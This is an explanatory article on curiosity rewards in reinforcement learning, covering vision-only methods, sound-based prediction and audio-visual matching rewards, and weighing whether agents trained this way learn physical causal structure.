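# Rewarding agents for what their senses fail to predict, and whether this teaches them physical causes

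## What is a sensory-prediction reward, and what would it mean to learn causes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. A sensory-prediction reward is a score the agent computes itself. The agent predicts what a camera, microphone or touch sensor will register next, and the score rises with the prediction's error. Researchers have built such rewards since 1990, mostly to get agents to explore when no task gives them a score. Some designers also argue that an agent that seeks out what it fails to predict will knock objects about and learn from this what causes what. In *Noisy Agents*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for mispredicting sounds and hypothesised that the agents could in this way "learn the underlying causal structure of the physical world".

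### An arm, a box and a block

Take a robot arm at a table. On the table lie a hollow red box and a solid blue block of the same size. Several times a second the arm's computer receives an observation $x_t$: a camera image and, depending on the design, a sound clip or the force on the gripper. It sends out an action $a_t$, a small movement of the joints, and the next observation $x_{t+1}$ arrives. The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that picks the action from the observation. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of future rewards,

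$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

Suppose an engineer wants the arm to lift the box, and awards one point whenever the box hangs ten centimetres above the table and zero otherwise. This is an extrinsic reward, or task reward, which is a score given from outside the agent for a set task. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they preceded higher scores than usual. But an untrained policy moves almost at random, and lifting takes a reach, a grip and a raise in the right order. If each happened by chance once in a hundred tries, all three would occur in the same try about once in a million. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the algorithm has no signal for improving the policy. The engineer can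 add points for partial progress, such as bringing the gripper nearer to the box, but then somebody has to write and debug such a score for every new task.

### Reward from failed predictions

An intrinsic reward is one that an agent computes from its own observations and models, without reference to a task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 of these rewards and sorts them into three families. Curiosity rewards, which include sensory-prediction rewards, depend on how well a model predicts. Entropy rewards are higher in situations the agent has rarely met. Competency rewards are higher for actions whose outcomes can be reliably told apart. They include empowerment, which is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will sense afterwards.

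The basic recipe needs one extra component, a forward model: a network $f$ that predicts what the sensors will register next from the present observation and the action. The reward is its prediction error, the measured distance between what it predicted and what the sensors then registered:

$$r_t = \big\|\, f(\phi(x_t), a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \,\big\|^2 .$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for an encoder, which turns a raw image of thousands of pixels into a shorter list of numbers called features. Without an encoder, the forward model has to predict every pixel.

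The arm at the table might at first only wave in empty air, so its forward model learns that objects stay where they are. Then a stray swing hits the box. The forward model predicted a stationary box, but the camera shows it sliding, and the distance between prediction and observation becomes the reward. The learning algorithm makes such swings more likely. Meanwhile, the forward model trains on the same recordings, so after enough hits it predicts the slide and the reward fades. The policy can then get more reward only by finding something else the model predicts wrongly. The policy is thus trained to increase the same prediction error that the forward model is trained to reduce.

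*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts from surprisal, $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$, which is large when the model gave the actual outcome a low probability. If the model's probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, surprisal equals the squared distance between that guess and the outcome, up to a scale factor and a constant.

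### From psychology to deep networks

The comparison in the formula has a precedent in psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, several psychologists objected to theories that reduced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger. Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, credit Robert White and Daniel Berlyne with originating the idea of intrinsic reward. William Dember and Robert Earl proposed in 1957 that intrinsically motivated behaviour comes from a discrepancy between a person's expectations and the properties of the stimulus. J. McVicker Hunt added in 1965 that children and adults look for an optimal amount of incongruity, between complete certainty and complete uncertainty. The basic formula has no such optimum, because the reward always increases with the error.

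The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea to neural networks. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version to 1990. Its reward was proportional to the model's prediction errors. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes how the reward for a situation shrinks as the model improves, so that the controller gets "bored" and moves on. But where the environment is partly random, the model keeps making errors without improving, so the controller stays. Schmidhuber therefore rewarded the change in the model's reliability instead of the error itself. In a simulated world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster under this reward than under random search.

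The method's best-known weakness, its attraction to noise, was on record within a year of the method itself. Researchers still returned to the plain error reward, largely for practical reasons, once they trained deep networks on images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) considered rewarding learning progress but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. Work on that problem has since resumed. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds directly on the two early rewards, and *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a study of curiosity for robots, describes two ways of approximating progress: comparing the model's current error with that of a slowly updated copy, and subtracting a learned estimate of how much error to expect.

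### Four methods that use vision alone

Experiments on sound and touch usually take vision-only curiosity, an intrinsic reward computed from images alone, as their point of comparison. Four methods recur.

Pathak and colleagues introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in 2017. They worried that a camera records much that has nothing to do with the agent, such as leaves moving in a breeze, and that a reward for mispredicted pixels would keep the agent watching the leaves. ICM therefore trains its encoder on a side task called inverse dynamics, which is to predict from the features of two successive images which action came between them. For this, the features must encode the gripper and whatever it pushes, but they don't need to encode the leaves. A forward model then predicts the next features from the present features and the action, and the reward is its squared error times a scaling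 constant. However, Burda and colleagues warn that such features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. At the table, the gripper's position is enough to show which way the arm moved, so inverse dynamics doesn't require the features to encode that the box is hollow.

Prediction in random features keeps the forward model and drops the side task. The encoder is a network with random weights that nobody ever trains. This sounds unpromising, but a frozen encoder gives the forward model a target that holds still, and a random one still preserves a good deal of a simple image. Burda and colleagues ran curiosity-driven agents without any extrinsic reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. Agents with random features collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games, against 75% for features from inverse dynamics.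 Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The trained features did appear to carry over better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

Random Network Distillation (RND), despite its similar name, has no forward model at all. In this method, which comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, two networks look at the same image. One has fixed random weights, the other trains to reproduce its output, and the reward is the remaining mismatch:

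$$r_t = \big\|\, \hat g(x_{t+1}) - g(x_{t+1}) \,\big\|^2 .$$

The trained network $\hat g$ imitates the fixed network $g$ well on images like those it was trained on and badly on others, so the reward measures how unfamiliar an image is. The formula does not include the action. This doesn't hinder exploration. Without a game score, an RND agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. But it limits what the reward can teach about causes, because $\hat g$ is trained to predict a random network's output for an image rather than the effect of an action.

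Ensemble disagreement replaces the single forward model with several. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five, each from different starting weights and on a different random sample of the agent's experience, and rewarded the spread of their predictions around the average prediction $\bar f$:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\, f_k(x_t, a_t) - \bar f(x_t, a_t) \,\big\|^2 .$$

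The reward is meant to separate reducible uncertainty, which more data would remove, from irreducible uncertainty, which is randomness that remains however much the agent learns. If the arm has never touched the block, the five models make different predictions and the reward is high. If the arm has flipped a coin a thousand times, all five predict the same average of heads and tails, so the reward is close to zero even though each prediction is wrong on every flip. The formula does not include the sensed outcome $x_{t+1}$, so the agent can compute the reward for an action before carrying it out.

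That last property suits agents with a world model, a learned model of how the environment changes, in which the agent can try out actions before taking them. *InDRiVE* (2025), a study of simulated driving, rewards disagreement inside such a model and uses ICM and RND as baselines. When Keller and colleagues tested their 24 rewards in one common world-model design, the simplest reward, plain prediction error, was among the strongest in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agents played from images.

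### Why designers turned to sound and touch

Contact between objects matters a great deal for learning how they behave, but it barely shows in an image. Gan and colleagues gave their game-playing agents greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. If the red box covered a 10-by-10 patch of such an image and a tap moved it by one pixel, about 20 pixels would change, ten along the front edge and ten along the back. That is less than 0.3% of the image, and the moving arm and its shadow would change far more. A reward that measures error over the whole image can therefore easily miss the contact.

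At that moment, a microphone would go from near silence to a knock, and a force sensor in the gripper would jump from almost nothing to a clear reading, whatever the lighting. Gan and colleagues give two reasons for using sound. Almost any collision, rub or slide produces a sound that stands out from the background in time and pitch, and that sound carries information about the material, such as whether an object is hard or soft, solid or hollow. For example, one knock on the closed red box reveals that it is hollow, which no picture of it can show.

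Most of these designs use cross-modal prediction, which means predicting one sense from another. The network receives the camera image and the planned action, and predicts the sound or the force. To predict a knock correctly, it must infer from the image whether the arm will make contact, and with which object. This is a good argument that sound and touch direct the reward towards contact. Whether they also direct the agent towards knowledge of causes depends on what counts as such knowledge.

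### Observing and intervening

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, tie causality to an agent's ability to intervene. Their definition uses two probabilities. The conditional probability $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance of $y$ when one observes $x$. The interventional probability $p(y \mid do(x))$ is the chance of $y$ when someone sets $x$ by acting on it. Wet ground is good evidence of rain, but wetting the ground with a hose does not make rain more likely. Causal structure is the set of facts about which variables change which others when one intervenes on them.

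The same gap can occur at the table. Suppose the workshop that made the objects paints everything hollow red and everything solid blue. In the arm's experience, red objects always make a hollow knock, so $p(\text{hollow knock} \mid \text{red}) = 1$. But if someone picks one of the two objects at random, paints it red, and strikes it, then $p(\text{hollow knock} \mid do(\text{red})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, because painting an object doesn't change whether it is hollow. A third factor, the workshop's habit, produced the perfect correlation. Statisticians call this confounding, and Lange and Kording stress that more of the same data cannot fix it. Fixing it requires either prior knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions.

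An agent with an arm does intervene, which is the strongest argument for the designers' hypothesis. The policy picks each movement from the current observation, perhaps with some added randomness. As long as the forward model receives everything the policy received, no hidden factor can influence both the movement and its result. The model's training data are then experimental data about movement, and they reveal $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, do(a_t))$, the effect of the movement itself. But the arm controls only its own movements and whatever they push around. It never sets an object's colour or whether the object is hollow, so the same data are purely observational about those properties.

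### Three claims in one

Discussions of these rewards often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the agent seeks out informative events. An experimenter can check this behaviour by counting how often the arm touches the box, but the count doesn't show what the agent retains. In *World Discovery Models*, Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019) made this distinction by dividing discovery into seeking information and building a statistical model of the world. They objected that researchers usually judged curious agents by their scores on tasks, which leaves open what the agents had learned about their surroundings. To check this, they trained a separate network to read off the true state of the simulated world from the agent's internal representation, without letting this training alter the representation.

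A stronger claim is that the agent predicts the effects of its actions. Given the picture of the box and a planned strike, its model predicts the slide and the knock. This can be tested by measuring the model's accuracy on strikes it did not train on. Lange and Kording note that the dynamics models of reinforcement learning inherently make such predictions, although the field has not traditionally discussed them in causal terms. They call a model causal if it keeps an agent's interventions distinct from its observations, and by that generous definition a forward model that takes the action as a separate input arguably qualifies. They also note that without an explicitly causal model, it is awkward to tell what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway, such as the motion of a ball that was already rolling across the table. Another limit is that ICM uses the forward model only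 to compute the reward. Deleting it after training would not change how the policy acts, so whatever the model has learned about effects need not be available to the policy.

The most demanding claim is that the agent has a causal model that still works when conditions change. Such a model has to keep mechanisms separate. In Lange and Kording's example, turning on the hose changes the state of the ground but not how rain wets it. Likewise, painting the block changes how it looks but not how it sounds when struck, while filling the box with sand changes its sound and weight but not its look. A forward model trained only on red hollow boxes and blue solid blocks could predict the sound of every strike on them perfectly and still predict a hollow sound for a solid block painted red. High accuracy under the old conditions wouldn't reveal this error, so a test has to change the conditions deliberately.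 The hypothesis in *Noisy Agents* concerns causal structure, but its experiments recorded game scores and collisions, which bear most directly on whether the agent seeks out events.

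## How does failing to predict a sound become a reward?

Gan and colleagues' agent first gathers a small collection of sounds and sorts them into types, which they call auditory events. It then predicts only the type of the next sound, and the reward is high when the agent gave a low probability to the type that follows. A simpler method could keep the prediction-error formula, which compares two lists of numbers, and replace the image features with a description of the sound. Gan and colleagues posted their method in 2020 and published it in 2022 at IROS, an international robotics conference.

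### Sorting sounds into types

Suppose the only sounds in a shooting game are near silence, the click of a gun, and an explosion. The agent isn't told that there are three. It receives short audio clips, each a long series of amplitude values, and two clips of the same explosion can differ at almost every value if the explosion starts a few milliseconds later in one of them. Gan and colleagues therefore describe sounds by their textures, a set of summary statistics from research on human hearing. Such statistics include the average loudness of each frequency band and how much that loudness varies during the clip. They hardly change when the explosion starts slightly later.

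The agent then spends about 10,000 interactions with the game collecting clips. An agent that acted at random might hear almost nothing but silence in that time, so during this stage it gets a reward for unfamiliar sounds. The program keeps a set of cluster centres, which are points in the space of sound textures that each stand for a group of similar clips. The reward is the distance from the new clip $s_{t+1}$ to the nearest centre:

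$$r_t = \min_k \big\|\, s_{t+1} - c_k \,\big\| .$$

Suppose two statistics are enough to describe a clip. Silence has its centre at (0, 0), the click has its centre at (3, 0), and the first explosion lands at (3, 4). The explosion is 5 units from silence and 4 from the click, so the reward is 4. The program updates the centres as clips come in. Once explosions have a centre at (3, 4), another explosion at (3, 4.2) earns only 0.2, so the agent can earn more by finding a sound it hasn't heard. This first reward doesn't involve prediction yet. Like the mismatch in Random Network Distillation, it measures unfamiliarity and doesn't take the agent's action into account.

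When the 10,000 interactions are over, a standard procedure called K-means settles the types. It starts with $K$ centres, assigns each clip to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its clips, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This searches for the centres that minimise the total squared distance

$$\sum_i \min_k \big\|\, s_i - c_k \,\big\|^2 ,$$

although it can get stuck at a solution that is merely good. Every later clip gets the label of its nearest centre.

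Fixing the types this early means that they may not fit sounds the agent hears later. In the main Atari experiment, 10,000 interactions are about a thousandth of the 10 million training steps. If a siren first sounds on the game's third level, which the agent reaches much later, it gets the label of the old sound it most resembles. Having too few types may also give the click and the explosion the same label, while having too many may split one explosion into several types that the agent can't tell apart in advance.

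### Predicting the next type

In the second stage, a network receives the encoded image and the chosen action, and outputs a probability for each type. Its error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the type $k_{t+1}$ that actually followed. The same number serves as the agent's reward:

$$r_t = -\ln p\big(k_{t+1} \mid \phi(x_t), a_t\big).$$

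The reward is again surprisal, computed for a type of sound instead of a list of image features. Suppose the agent's ship faces an enemy and the agent fires. The network assigns a probability of 0.7 to silence, 0.2 to a click and 0.1 to an explosion. If silence follows, the reward is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$. A click would give a reward of 1.61 and an explosion 2.30, more than six times the reward for silence. Proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that keeps each update from changing the policy too much, then makes firing in such situations more likely.

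The reward fades because the network trains on the same explosion. Before it outputs probabilities, it computes one score per type, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A training step raises the score of the type that occurred in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers each other score in proportion to that type's own $p$. So the first explosion moves the explosion's score up by 0.9, silence down by 0.7 and the click down by 0.2, if the step size is 1. Four explosions in a row, after the same picture and the same action, would go like this:

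| Explosion | Probability given beforehand | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Second | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Third | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Fourth | 0.72 | 0.32 |

By the fourth, a successful shot earns less than an uneventful one did at the start. A real network learns in much smaller steps, so the reward fades more slowly. It also uses the same weights for every picture, so practice on one enemy lowers the reward for shooting others that look like it.

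The reward depends on how wrong the prediction is, not on loudness. Once the network expects an explosion with probability 0.9 and silence with probability 0.05, a shot that misses and is followed by silence earns $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$. If losing a life always sets off the same tune, the network soon predicts the tune, and dying earns almost nothing. A silent event, such as a door sliding open, also earns almost nothing if the network expected silence, however much the picture changes.

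For the reward to fade, the picture and the action must also contain enough information to predict the sound. If explosions follow one shot in ten for reasons that the picture doesn't show, then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 may already be the best possible prediction. The average reward for firing is then $0.7 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times 1.61 + 0.1 \times 2.30$, or about 0.80, and it stays there however long the network trains.

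### Twenty games without a score

Gan and colleagues tested the method on 20 Atari games against four vision-only methods: the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, prediction in random features, Random Network Distillation and ensemble disagreement. They trained each kind of agent three times per game, from different random starting points. Each agent trained for 10 million steps on intrinsic reward alone, and the researchers used the game score only to compare results. The sound agents did better than the vision-only agents in 15 of the 20 games. If all five methods were equally good, each would come first in about four games by chance. Three runs are few for judging any single game, but the overall lead is too large to put down to chance.

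The lead is harder to interpret because the agents never saw the points that the researchers counted. They collected points as a by-product of looking for sounds they could not predict, which works only if sounds and points tend to occur in the same places. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that sound effects in Atari games often correlate with achievements, and that the relation between sound and reward in nature is probably much more complicated. A game designer who adds a jingle to a coin has in effect marked coins as important. An agent that only watches sees a few pixels disappear, but one that also listens can benefit from the jingle without access to the score.

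This makes the Atari result better evidence for the usefulness of game sounds than of sound in general. The same applies to a separate test on five hard games, in which adding the sound reward to the game score raised returns. The sound reward is still different from a task reward. Once the agent has learned to predict a coin's jingle, collecting the coin earns no more sound reward, though it still earns points.

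### A robot on a billiard table

A second experiment removed the game designer's annotations. Gan and colleagues placed a rolling robot on a billiard table in a simulated, nearly photorealistic 3D world where objects make a noise when they collide. At each step the robot received an 84-by-84-pixel image and 50 milliseconds of sound, and chose either to move in one of eight directions or to stop. Each action lasted four frames. Training ran for 200,000 steps, a fiftieth as many as the Atari runs, with eight copies of the environment running in parallel.

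Because there was no score to report, the researchers counted collisions and tracked the intrinsic reward over time. The robot that predicted sounds interacted with objects more than robots trained with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or Random Network Distillation did. Gan and colleagues saw two faults in the vision-only rewards. Errors in predicting image features did not accurately reflect small changes in an object's state, so a collision made little difference to the reward. The reward could also shrink quickly during training, because the predictive model settled on a stable representation of the scene.

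The first observation supports the argument for sound. The second is weaker evidence, because the sound reward must also shrink once the robot can predict its collisions. Shrinking is a problem only if it happens before the robot has had any contact worth learning from. Different methods' rewards are also on different scales, so a steeper fall in one curve doesn't necessarily mean the robot has less left to learn.

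The collision count shows that the reward produces the intended behaviour, but not how well the robot's network predicted the collisions. Collisions are presumably the main source of noise on a billiard table, so a robot that seeks unpredicted noises will almost necessarily collide with things. A much cruder robot rewarded for any loud noise would probably collide even more often, without needing to predict anything.

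### Which parts of the method matter

Gan and colleagues ran ablations, tests in which they removed or replaced the method's parts one at a time. Most of these tests used three games (Amidar, Battle Zone and Carnival), with 2 million steps per run.

In the most informative comparison, the network predicted the raw sound textures instead of the type of sound. Agents that predicted types earned more points. Gan and colleagues suspect that types give more structured knowledge of the world. A simpler explanation may be that sorting sounds into types throws away detail the agent has no way to predict. Suppose every explosion in a game sounds slightly different because an engine is humming at a different pitch underneath. A network that must predict the exact texture cannot predict the hum, so even a familiar explosion keeps earning some reward. A network that only has to predict "explosion" can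 be completely right, and its reward can then fall to zero.

Another experiment left out the second stage. Agents kept the first reward, the distance to the nearest cluster centre, for the whole of training, so they were rewarded only for finding unfamiliar sounds. They earned about as much as agents that predicted textures, but less than agents that predicted which type of sound their action would produce. Of all the paper's results, the second comparison comes closest to showing that prediction itself helps, since both groups heard the same games.

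The researchers also compared ways of collecting the agent's first 10,000 interactions. When the agent acted at random, its later results were worse and the sound clusters lay closer together. This fits the worry about fixing the types early, because an agent that has heard only silence and clicks by the time K-means runs will have no separate type for explosions.

The four competing methods used only vision, so they may have lost simply because they had no sound input. In the last test, Gan and colleagues gave all four sound features as an additional input and compared them with their own method in five games. Their method still won clearly. But the competitors still had to predict the next image features, with sound only as an aid. The test shows that adding sound as an input isn't enough to match Gan and colleagues' method, but it doesn't show how well ensemble disagreement, for example,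 would do if its five models predicted types of sound.

In the 20 games, the sound agents predicted a different sense from the vision-only agents, and they also predicted types instead of features. The ablation with raw textures shows that the use of types matters. The comparison lacks an agent that sorts *images* into types and predicts the next type, which would show how much of the lead came from sound itself. Without that agent, the 15 wins can be attributed only to sound and types together.

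### Games where the method fails

In the main text, Gan and colleagues name two games in which their agents did badly, Freeway and Time Pilot. In the supplement, they list more and offer an explanation. They group the 20 games by dominant sound: events such as an explosion or a collected coin, actions such as shooting or jumping, and background noise or music. They conclude that their method works best with event sounds and less well with action sounds, and that it does worse than competing methods when the sound is mostly meaningless background, as in Crazy Climber, Ms. Pac-Man, Gopher, Tutankham, Wizard of Wor and Battle Zone.

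The paper's own classification contradicts this, since it lists only two of the six games, Crazy Climber and Battle Zone, under background sounds. Ms. Pac-Man is under events and the other three are under actions. These four games may also have annoying tunes, but then the dominant sound does not explain the failure. The counts are also inconsistent, because the six games and the two from the main text make eight, while 15 wins in 20 games leave at most five losses. Some of the eight must have been wins or near ties by the main text's count.

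Putting the eight names next to the classification nevertheless gives a fairly clear pattern:

| Dominant sound | Games in the class | Games named as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 6 | Ms. Pac-Man |
| Actions | 9 | Gopher, Tutankham, Wizard of Wor |
| Background | 5 | Battle Zone, Crazy Climber, Freeway, Time Pilot |

The share of failures rises from one in six to one in three to four in five. Background sound is therefore a plausible cause of trouble in general, although it is a poor explanation for half of the games on the combined list. The pattern is only suggestive, because each class contains so few games and someone had to judge which sound dominates in each game. Battle Zone is a further difficulty, because Gan and colleagues chose it for its apparent sound effects as one of the three games in most of the ablations.

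The way the reward works suggests that background sound could do harm, and that music would be worse than a constant hum. With a hum, all clips get the same label, the network predicts that label with near certainty, and the reward is close to zero whatever the agent does. Now suppose a tune moves among three notes in an order that has nothing to do with the picture. The network can do no better than give each note a probability of one third, so the reward at every step is $-\ln \tfrac13 = 1.10$, more than three times the 0.32 for the fourth explosion in the example above. The agent gets this reward whether it shoots, jumps or stands still, so it learns nothing about which action to prefer. Music can also drown out the effects, so that K-means groups clips by the note that was playing rather than by what happened in the game.

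Part of the problem is that the network receives only the current picture and the action, so it cannot use earlier notes to predict a repeating tune. *A conceptual framework for learning to listen by reward* (2026), a proposal for agents that sense the world by sound alone, gives the agent all of the audio up to the present step. With that input, a prediction network could learn the tune, and the music would stop earning reward. However, the proposal rewards the agent for reaching a sound source it has not yet found, an idea inspired by how infants move towards a sound and touch whatever is making it. This reward presumably requires information from outside the agent about where the sources are, which makes it closer to a task reward than to a reward for failed predictions.

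Sounds that do carry information can also encourage harmful behavior. Gan and colleagues give the example of a car horn, which is a useful sign that a self-driving car has got into an unexpected situation. A car that explored by seeking out honks would endanger people.

### From games to robot arms

Most of what a robot arm does at a table makes no sound, a problem that hardly arises in a noisy arcade game. *Impact Makes a Sound and Sound Makes an Impact* (2022) encountered this problem when testing a sound-based curiosity reward on simulated arms. Suppose one movement in a hundred makes a noise. If a network has learned to expect silence with probability 0.99, the reward is 0.01 for each silent movement and 4.61 for a knock. The knock stands out, but until the first one happens, the reward gives the arm almost no guidance. The problem is milder than with a task reward for lifting a box,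 since a knock takes only one lucky swing.

The arms interacted with objects more than arms trained with the vision-only Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which agrees with the result from the billiard table. Unlike in the Atari ablation, a network that predicted only whether there would be a sound did about as well as one that predicted the sound's features. If nearly every sound on a table means that the arm has touched something, then knowing whether there was a sound may provide most of the information that exploration needs. Sorting sounds into types would help mainly where different kinds of sound mean different things. An arm can therefore explore well without its network learning what distinguishes a hollow knock from a solid one, although that distinction was one of the attractions of using sound.

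The most recent work has moved to real objects and dropped the error-based reward. In *CAVER*, Macesanu, Folefack and colleagues (2025) built a robot that taps household objects to learn how they sound. Closing the gripper of a Franka arm loads a spring, which then drives a metal rod against the surface. Each strike has nearly the same force and is gentle enough not to move the object, so differences between recordings come from the objects, not the arm. The robot stores each recording with visual features of the object, the part it struck and a small patch around the point of impact. To predict the sound of a new point, it retrieves the recording from the stored point that looks most similar.

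The same comparison decides where to strike next. The robot's uncertainty about a candidate point $x$ is its visual distance to the most similar point in the set $\mathcal S$ of points already struck:

$$U(x) = \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} d_v(x, s).$$

The robot strikes the candidate with the highest value. This value has nearly the same form as the reward in the first stage of the 2020 method, except that it measures the distance between pictures instead of sounds. As with ensemble disagreement, the robot can compute the value before it acts, so no policy has to learn from rewards by trial and error. This matters when every strike takes real time. Macesanu and colleagues report that their striking tool showed no measurable wear after 1,800 samples, which is a large number for a real arm but less than a hundredth of the steps that the simulated billiard robot took.

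Visual distance is a useful guide only if things that look different tend to sound different. Macesanu and colleagues assume this, but they also used a separate dataset of synthetic impact sounds to weight the visual features so that distance in appearance would match distance in sound as closely as possible. In tests on several household scenes, their method reduced the error in predicting sounds at points the robot had not struck faster than the other exploration strategies they tried. The recordings were also useful for later tasks. A classifier that used both sight and sound identified materials with up to 87% accuracy. The robot reproduced melodies from audio alone with 66% accuracy, and recognised from sound which action a person had performed with 42% accuracy, compared with 27% for human listeners.

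These results go beyond counting collisions because they concern what the robot can predict. But the robot ignores its prediction errors when choosing where to strike. Suppose two white mugs look alike, but one is ceramic and the other plastic. After the robot taps the ceramic mug, $U$ is low for the plastic one, although the robot's prediction for it will be wrong. In practice the robot still taps the plastic mug, because it must strike every object once before returning to any of them. Once that tap has revealed the error, $U$ at that point is zero, so the formula gives the robot no reason to return and investigate, whereas a reward for prediction error would. However, if a loose lid rattled differently at every tap, a robot with that reward might keep tapping it for as long as the experiment ran, while a robot guided by visual distance would move on after the first strike.

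## What if the agent asks whether a sight and a sound belong together?

Gan and colleagues' network has to predict which type of sound comes next, and it keeps failing wherever the answer depends partly on chance. Judging whether a given sound could belong to a given picture is easier. Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta (2020), in *See, Hear, Explore*, use that judgement to give their agent a curiosity reward whenever it comes across an image and a sound that a network doesn't recognise as a genuine pair.

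### True pairs and shuffled pairs

The network, called a discriminator, takes an image $v$ and a sound $s$. It outputs a number $D(v,s)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that both come from the same moment. An encoder with random, untrained weights turns the image into 512 features. The sound is represented by 512 numbers that describe its strength at different frequencies. In Atari games, each sound clip lasts a fifteenth of a second.

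The agent's own recordings supply the training examples. Dean and colleagues cut these into stretches of 128 time steps. Half of the time, the discriminator gets an image with its own sound. The other half, it gets the image with a sound $s'$ from a random step in the same stretch. Its loss is

$$L_t = \begin{cases} -\ln D(v_t, s_t) & \text{for a true pair,} \\[4pt] -w_t \ln\big(1 - D(v_t, s'_t)\big) & \text{for a shuffled pair,} \end{cases} \qquad w_t = \frac{\| s_t - s'_t \|}{\text{average } \| s - s' \|}.$$

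The weight $w_t$ deals with shuffled pairs that look genuine. If an image of empty sky is paired with silence from another moment instead of its own, the result is identical to a true pair, and penalizing the discriminator for accepting it would contradict what it learns from true pairs. Because the two sounds are the same, the weight is zero and the example has no effect on training. Replacing silence with an explosion gets more weight than the average swap. The idea is sensible, but *See, Hear, Explore* includes no experiment without the weight. A reviewer asked for one in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020).

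The agent's reward uses only the true pair:

$$r_t = -\ln D(v_t, s_t).$$

Suppose that in a shooting game, explosions have so far occurred only when an enemy ship burst. Then the agent shoots a rock for the first time, and it explodes. The discriminator has received rocks with explosions only as shuffled pairs, so it might output 0.05, which gives a reward of $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$. After it has trained on enough exploding rocks as true pairs, its output might rise to 0.9, and the reward would drop to 0.11.

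The policy receives only images, which keeps the comparison with vision-only agents fair. Sound influences its behaviour only through the reward. The discriminator doesn't receive the action, so it learns which sights and sounds occur together but not what the agent did to cause them.

### When random sounds stop earning reward

Dean and colleagues use a button that makes one of three sounds at random to illustrate the advantage of matching. As with the three-note tune, a network that predicts the sound would reward every press with 1.10, however often the agent had pressed the button. A discriminator could learn that all three sounds belong with the button and stop rewarding presses.

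A short calculation shows when this works. Leave the weight aside for simplicity. Let $p(s)$ be the share of all time steps at which a sound occurs, and $p(s \mid v)$ its share among the steps with a particular picture. Since half of the training pairs are true and half are shuffled, pairs of $v$ and $s$ turn up as true and as shuffled in the ratio $p(s \mid v)$ to $p(s)$. The best possible output and the resulting reward are therefore

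$$D^*(v,s) = \frac{p(s \mid v)}{p(s \mid v) + p(s)}, \qquad r = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{p(s)}{p(s \mid v)}\right).$$

The reward is small if the sound is much more common with this picture than in general. If the agent presses the button on 3% of steps, each sound accompanies a third of the button pictures and 1% of all pictures. The discriminator can then output 0.97, which gives a reward of 0.03.

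But the shuffled sounds come from the same 128 steps as the picture. If the agent does nothing except press the button, every shuffled sound is also a button sound, and nothing distinguishes true pairs from shuffled ones. The best output is then one half. The same happens with background music that has nothing to do with the picture:

| Situation, after long training | Reward for prediction error | Reward for a doubtful match |
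|---|---|---|
| Button pressed occasionally | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| Button pressed at every step | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Tune of three random notes | 1.10 | 0.69 |

So matching removes the incentive to go to the button, but an agent that already pressed it repeatedly could keep earning a moderate reward. In the game Alien, agents got stuck repeating a broadly similar trick.

Several reviewers raised similar doubts. One pointed out that researchers had known since Schmidhuber's 1991 work that rewarding errors attracts agents to noise, and suspected that repetitive background sounds caused the same problem here. In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, Dean and colleagues conceded that their method would not overcome a purely random environment, but maintained that it would still reduce the problem because the discriminator concentrates on any regularities. The calculation supports both claims.

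Two reviewers also objected that in real life the source of a sound is often out of view. Dean and colleagues answered that context can be enough. For example, the sound of a microwave goes with a kitchen even if the microwave isn't visible. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the discriminator would classify the sound as a match because kitchens and microwaves occur together, without having to identify the microwave as the source.

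Another reviewer asked what "association" meant beyond two things happening at once. Dean and colleagues replied that they meant information shared between the senses, which comes from the physical processes behind both, and that their method tests for it by checking whether the sight and the sound coincide. With the red box and the blue block, the discriminator would learn from this test that hollow knocks go with red objects. It would learn this equally well whether redness made objects hollow or the workshop painted hollow objects red.

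### Twelve Atari games

Dean and colleagues trained agents on 12 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three runs per method. As in Gan and colleagues' experiments, the agents never had access to the game score. The matching agents scored higher than agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement in 9 games, and higher than agents rewarded for mispredicting future image features in 8.

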